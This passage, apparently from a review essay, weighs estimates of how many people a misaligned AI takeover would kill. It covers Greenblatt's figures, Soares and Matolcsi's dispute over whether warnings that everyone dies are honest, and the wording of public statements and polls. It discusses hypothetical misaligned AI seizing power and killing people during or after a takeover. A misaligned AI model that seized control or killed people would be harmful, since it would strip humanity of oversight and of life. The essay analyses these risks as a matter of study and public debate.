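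*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) looks for conditions under which people avoid catastrophe instead of estimating a probability. It starts with a world where people can credibly punish a misaligned superintelligence, then weakens their position in three steps. First, the superintelligence is too strong to punish but must compete with rivals for what people produce. Then it has no rivals, and finally it also has no long-term stake in humanity's future. This last case is the closest to Greenblatt's AI with no motive. In the earlier cases, people are protected because they still have something to offer, which Greenblatt mentions in his calculation only as a possible reason for an AI to kill fewer people during a takeover.

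Two papers from 2026 also avoid turning their models' assumptions into forecasts. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) tries many combinations of parameters and counts how many satisfy one of its conditions for coexistence. It starts with a favourable case, in which AI systems depend entirely on people to restore them after a shared failure. When three of the four parameter ranges are relaxed, between 62.9% and 88.9% of combinations still satisfy the condition. These percentages would be chances of survival only if every combination were equally likely in the real world, and the paper notes that there is no suitable historical record for estimating one parameter, the probability of a large shared failure.

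Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give a probability. They trace separate paths to extinction, in which an initial failure spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and preservation or recovery fails. Each step needs its own evidence. They also reject multiplying the same risk factors together for every path, because the factors that matter in a sudden conflict may not matter in a gradual loss of control.

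That objection applies to Greenblatt's calculation when one fact affects several inputs. For example, a weak AI in a close race might have to kill people to win power and also be unable to delay its expansion afterwards, while a dominant AI might have neither problem. Suppose that half of takeovers are by weak AIs, with an average toll of 40% from the takeover and 50% from expansion, and half are by dominant AIs, with 10% from each. The averages are 25% and 30%, close to Greenblatt's. Treating them as independent gives a combined toll of 48%. Working out each kind of takeover separately gives 70% and 19%, or about 45% on average. The average hardly changes, but the toll in either kind of takeover is far from 45%.

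## Whether warnings should say that takeover means everyone dies

The estimated chance of extinction given takeover can be 22% or 90%, depending mainly on one disputed input. The best-known public warning, Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, gives no such range, and they predict in its title that everyone dies. Some people who also fear a takeover think predictions like this mislead the public.

### The complaint about honesty

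The dispute goes back to the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and that many people took Soares to mean the same. The commenter argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. A speaker who predicts near-certain death while privately thinking survival fairly likely would therefore be deceiving listeners about what matters most to them.

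The commenter compared this to climate change, where activists shouldn't claim that one missed emissions target will soon kill everyone, even though missing it would do real harm. The commenter also thought Soares had a particular reason to check his claim, because he cares most about the future of the wider universe and a prediction of death wins support for what he already wants. It would be easy not to examine such a convenient claim carefully enough.

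At least one reader had wrongly thought that nearly everyone in the field gave extinction more than a 90% chance if AI was misaligned, and was surprised to find much lower numbers in the comments.

Matolcsi made a harsher accusation in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, answering Soares's suggestion that a successful civilisation might prefer to keep its planets instead of trading them to an AI elsewhere to spare people. If that is the real objection, Matolcsi wrote, then people who warn parents about their children's deaths should add that promising one-billionth of humanity's future resources could make those deaths much less likely, but that they themselves would rather keep their options open. Otherwise, he wrote, they should admit that humanity's cosmic potential is almost all they care about, and leave the children out of their warnings.

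This accusation works only against someone who thinks the payment would save the children and still refuses to make it. Soares mostly doubted that it would save them, but he also argued that one big universe is worth more than two small ones. A frightened parent would probably find that reason strange.

Matolcsi thought speakers could still truthfully warn of a fairly big chance that AI would kill people's children, since his own scheme might fail and a takeover could be very violent. He objected to people who put the chance of literally everyone dying above 80% without explaining what was wrong with his argument.

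### Soares's reply

Soares denied misleading anyone, saying that he does expect what people ordinarily call death. He said he had given the alternatives limited attention but saw no plausible future for humanity that didn't involve something like the destruction of everyone's bodies.

He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would live on in the Solar System with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. The commenter answered that survivors with a small share of resources might have more space and much better technology than that. Both thought a speaker should use "die" only for something that listeners would recognise as death, so they disagreed mainly about what would happen.

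Soares considered some kinds of revival possible, such as aliens restoring people from stored brain scans or a distant civilisation rescuing them in a simulation. But he pointed out that most people believe in an afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers without mentioning it. In a later exchange under Matolcsi's post, he compared a compulsory caveat about aliens to telling people to wear a seat belt unless it turns out nobody can ever really die.

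The seat belt comparison is reasonable for revival after death, but it doesn't cover the survival that Greenblatt thinks fairly likely, in which an AI leaves people alive on Earth or moves them into shelters. If half the passengers in a type of crash usually survived, a warning that it kills everyone would be false, although wearing a seat belt would still be wise.

Soares thought it fair to say that AIs will kill us all, with the caveat that aliens might pay for our stored brain states and, he hoped, mostly do nice things with them. He was often happy to add the caveat when someone called him misleading, but he wouldn't include it in every conversation.

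Soares also thought that reassurance could mislead. He didn't consider it honest to tell people that they won't really die because someone with their genes and childhood, whose life diverged from theirs years ago, will wake up in a simulation elsewhere.

His other defence is weaker. He doubted that most people care mainly about themselves and their loved ones, and guessed that people who say they do would change their minds on reflection. Even if he is right, a listener who hasn't reflected still needs an accurate forecast of the deaths.

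Some critics were more concerned about omissions. A commenter on Matolcsi's post proposed that anyone who refutes a bad argument for survival should also mention the better ones, and thought Soares and Yudkowsky had repeatedly failed to do this. Soares had already made one such correction in 2023, in a note at the top of his post clarifying that it explains only why a truly indifferent AI would kill everyone.

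### The book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The title allows for no survivors, but the book's online supplement discusses several ways humans might survive, including in altered form or in small preserved worlds. Yudkowsky and Soares think these outcomes are unlikely and would mostly be terrible. They also write there that the title doesn't express complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save the friend.

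Greenblatt published his notes on deaths from AI takeover a week after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. His figures imply that the average person would have about a 50% chance of dying if AI took over. That risk is more than enough to justify an urgent warning, but if his figures are right, telling people that they will die would be an exaggeration.

One reviewer of the book agreed that the danger was serious, but put the chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%. The reviewer mainly objected to the book's near-certainty, which makes a ban look like the only hope and alignment research look futile. The 2.6% is hard to interpret because it covers disempowerment as well as death, but was calculated partly by multiplying by an 80% chance that a superintelligence would be able to kill everyone. An AI that couldn't do that might still be able to take over.

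A commenter on the review separated the two outcomes more clearly, suggesting that efforts to make today's chatbots pleasant might leave their distant successors with a slight concern for people. That concern could prevent extinction but not permanent disempowerment. On this view, the book's title could be wrong that everyone would die even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that humanity would lose its future.

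A few months earlier, Soares (2025) had defended blunt warnings in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He described a dinner where people worried about AI dared suggest only that it might help Iran with nuclear material. The elected official they were talking to expressed more worry about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also reported that five of the roughly seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached had strongly praised their book.

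These examples suggest that important people will listen to a blunt warning. They are weaker evidence that those people believe nobody would survive, since someone can praise a book for raising an important danger without agreeing with its title. One commenter on the essay didn't believe the title but agreed that people should state their concerns without embarrassment. The commenter would say plainly that AI poses a real existential risk and that society should do more about it. Shlegeris added that speakers shouldn't treat a claim as obvious when their audience finds it contentious.

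There is also little evidence about what persuades the public. A campaigner at PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of more powerful AI, had hoped to recruit people through other concerns and introduce extinction later. The organisers of a Facebook group of about 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material at its request, but nobody responded. The campaigner now thinks extinction should be central to everything the group does. This experience is a reason for campaigns to mention extinction, but they can do so without calling it certain.

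Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend, who had helped write it, thought a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares thought politicians had mistaken SB 1047 for ordinary regulation of a new industry because it didn't focus on extinction. He acknowledged that the veto fitted both explanations.

### Whether the difference should change priorities

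Christiano and Greenblatt both think the exact death toll should have little effect on how much people worry about takeover. Christiano considers a 10% chance of billions of deaths already unacceptable, and he also cares about losing the chance to build a flourishing civilisation. Greenblatt endorsed another commenter's summary of his view, which was that takeover is obviously bad and scary whether or not it kills everyone.

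A rough calculation suggests that the share of people a takeover would kill matters little to decisions about preventing one. Suppose a project lowers the chance of takeover by one percentage point, and eight billion people are alive. If a takeover kills 25% of people on average, the project saves 20 million lives in expectation. If it kills 90%, the project saves 72 million. Someone who counts only deaths should value the project 3.6 times as much in the second case. But this would change their decision only if the same effort could save between 20 and 72 million lives elsewhere. The difference matters even less to someone who also counts the loss of humanity's future, because that loss is much the same in both cases.

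There are still reasons to care how likely a takeover is to kill people. One commenter on Matolcsi's post thought that people with ordinary moral views should worry less about takeover if AIs might well spare them. Greenblatt called it "totally insane" to depend on being spared. He also warned that anyone concerned about people alive now should perhaps be very worried about the period before an AI has secured its power. This is a reason to give more attention to preventing mass killing during a takeover, and not just to what an AI would do afterwards.

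Soares complained about a related argument over whether AI has a 90% or "only" a 25% chance of killing us. These are overall probabilities and don't assume a takeover. He thought people caught up in this argument gave officials hesitant answers when they could have said confidently that the race to superintelligence was reckless. Shlegeris doubted this was a common reason for hesitation.

Another commenter argued that whether the estimate is 25% or 90% could affect what someone asks for. At 25%, the commenter said, a campaign to stop AI would make many possible futures much worse, so they wouldn't call for a stop without saying what kind. They compared such a call to Iranian leftists demanding an end to the Shah's rule when so much depended on what replaced it.

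Belief in a survivable takeover could also weaken efforts to prevent one. A commenter on LessWrong worried that people who expect a misaligned AI to be slightly kind will give takeover a lower priority and concentrate on stopping China or "bad" people from winning the AI race. The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, has already weighed these dangers against each other. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* quotes him as saying he didn't know whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

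Suppose that racing to develop AI lowers the chance of domination by a rival state by ten percentage points but raises the chance of AI takeover by ten points. A leader who thinks takeover would kill everyone has a strong reason not to race, while one who expects people to live comfortably under AI rule might take the risk. This is a good reason to mention the permanent loss of control whenever one says that people might survive. It isn't a reason to overstate how many would die, because the belief that people might survive could be true even if it encourages racing.

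### How public statements and polls word the risk

One commenter on Matolcsi's post suggested a warning that takeover has a high probability of killing billions and would probably be a mistake even if it didn't. Another thought this made the danger sound far too small, since a few billion deaths would undo only a few decades of population growth, while takeover would end humanity's control of its future. The first commenter then proposed mentioning both the loss of control and the likely deaths. This seems the best of the suggested wordings for someone who thinks survival is uncertain, because it doesn't assume that either outcome implies the other.

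The table compares six wordings. The first is the book's title, the second is Christiano's, the third comes from an opinion poll, and the fourth is from Christiano's September 2026 statement. The last two are general types of wording.

| Wording | What a reader can infer | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" | The speaker thinks superintelligence would almost certainly cause extinction | How likely anyone is to build it |
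| "AI takeover has a ~50% probability of killing billions" | The speaker thinks a takeover could easily be very deadly | How likely takeover is, and whether anyone survives |
| Reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority | The speaker takes extinction seriously | How likely it is, and whether it would involve a takeover |
| "Most people could die" if humanity loses control | The speaker thinks mass death is possible after a takeover | How likely mass death is, and whether anyone survives |
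| AI could threaten human survival | The speaker thinks many or all people might die | Whether the threat is to some people or to the whole species |
| Humanity could lose control of AI | The speaker thinks AI might escape human authority | Whether AI would take over, and whether anyone would die |

Even "billions" is ambiguous, because two billion deaths would be far less than half of humanity.

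A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* cited an undated US poll in which 55% agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 12% disagreed. The question repeats a statement that many AI researchers and company heads signed in 2023. The poll shows broad support for reducing the risk, but it doesn't show that 55% of Americans expect extinction. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance could easily agree, as could someone who thinks it would come from terrorists using AI and not from a takeover. The poll also doesn't measure how likely people think they would be to survive an AI takeover.

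Mild wording can also hide a prediction of mass death. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI kills nearly everyone. Another commenter complained that its writers often described the scenario in public by saying that AI could "move against humans" or "end up taking over". Someone who heard only those phrases might reasonably imagine a takeover that most people survive.
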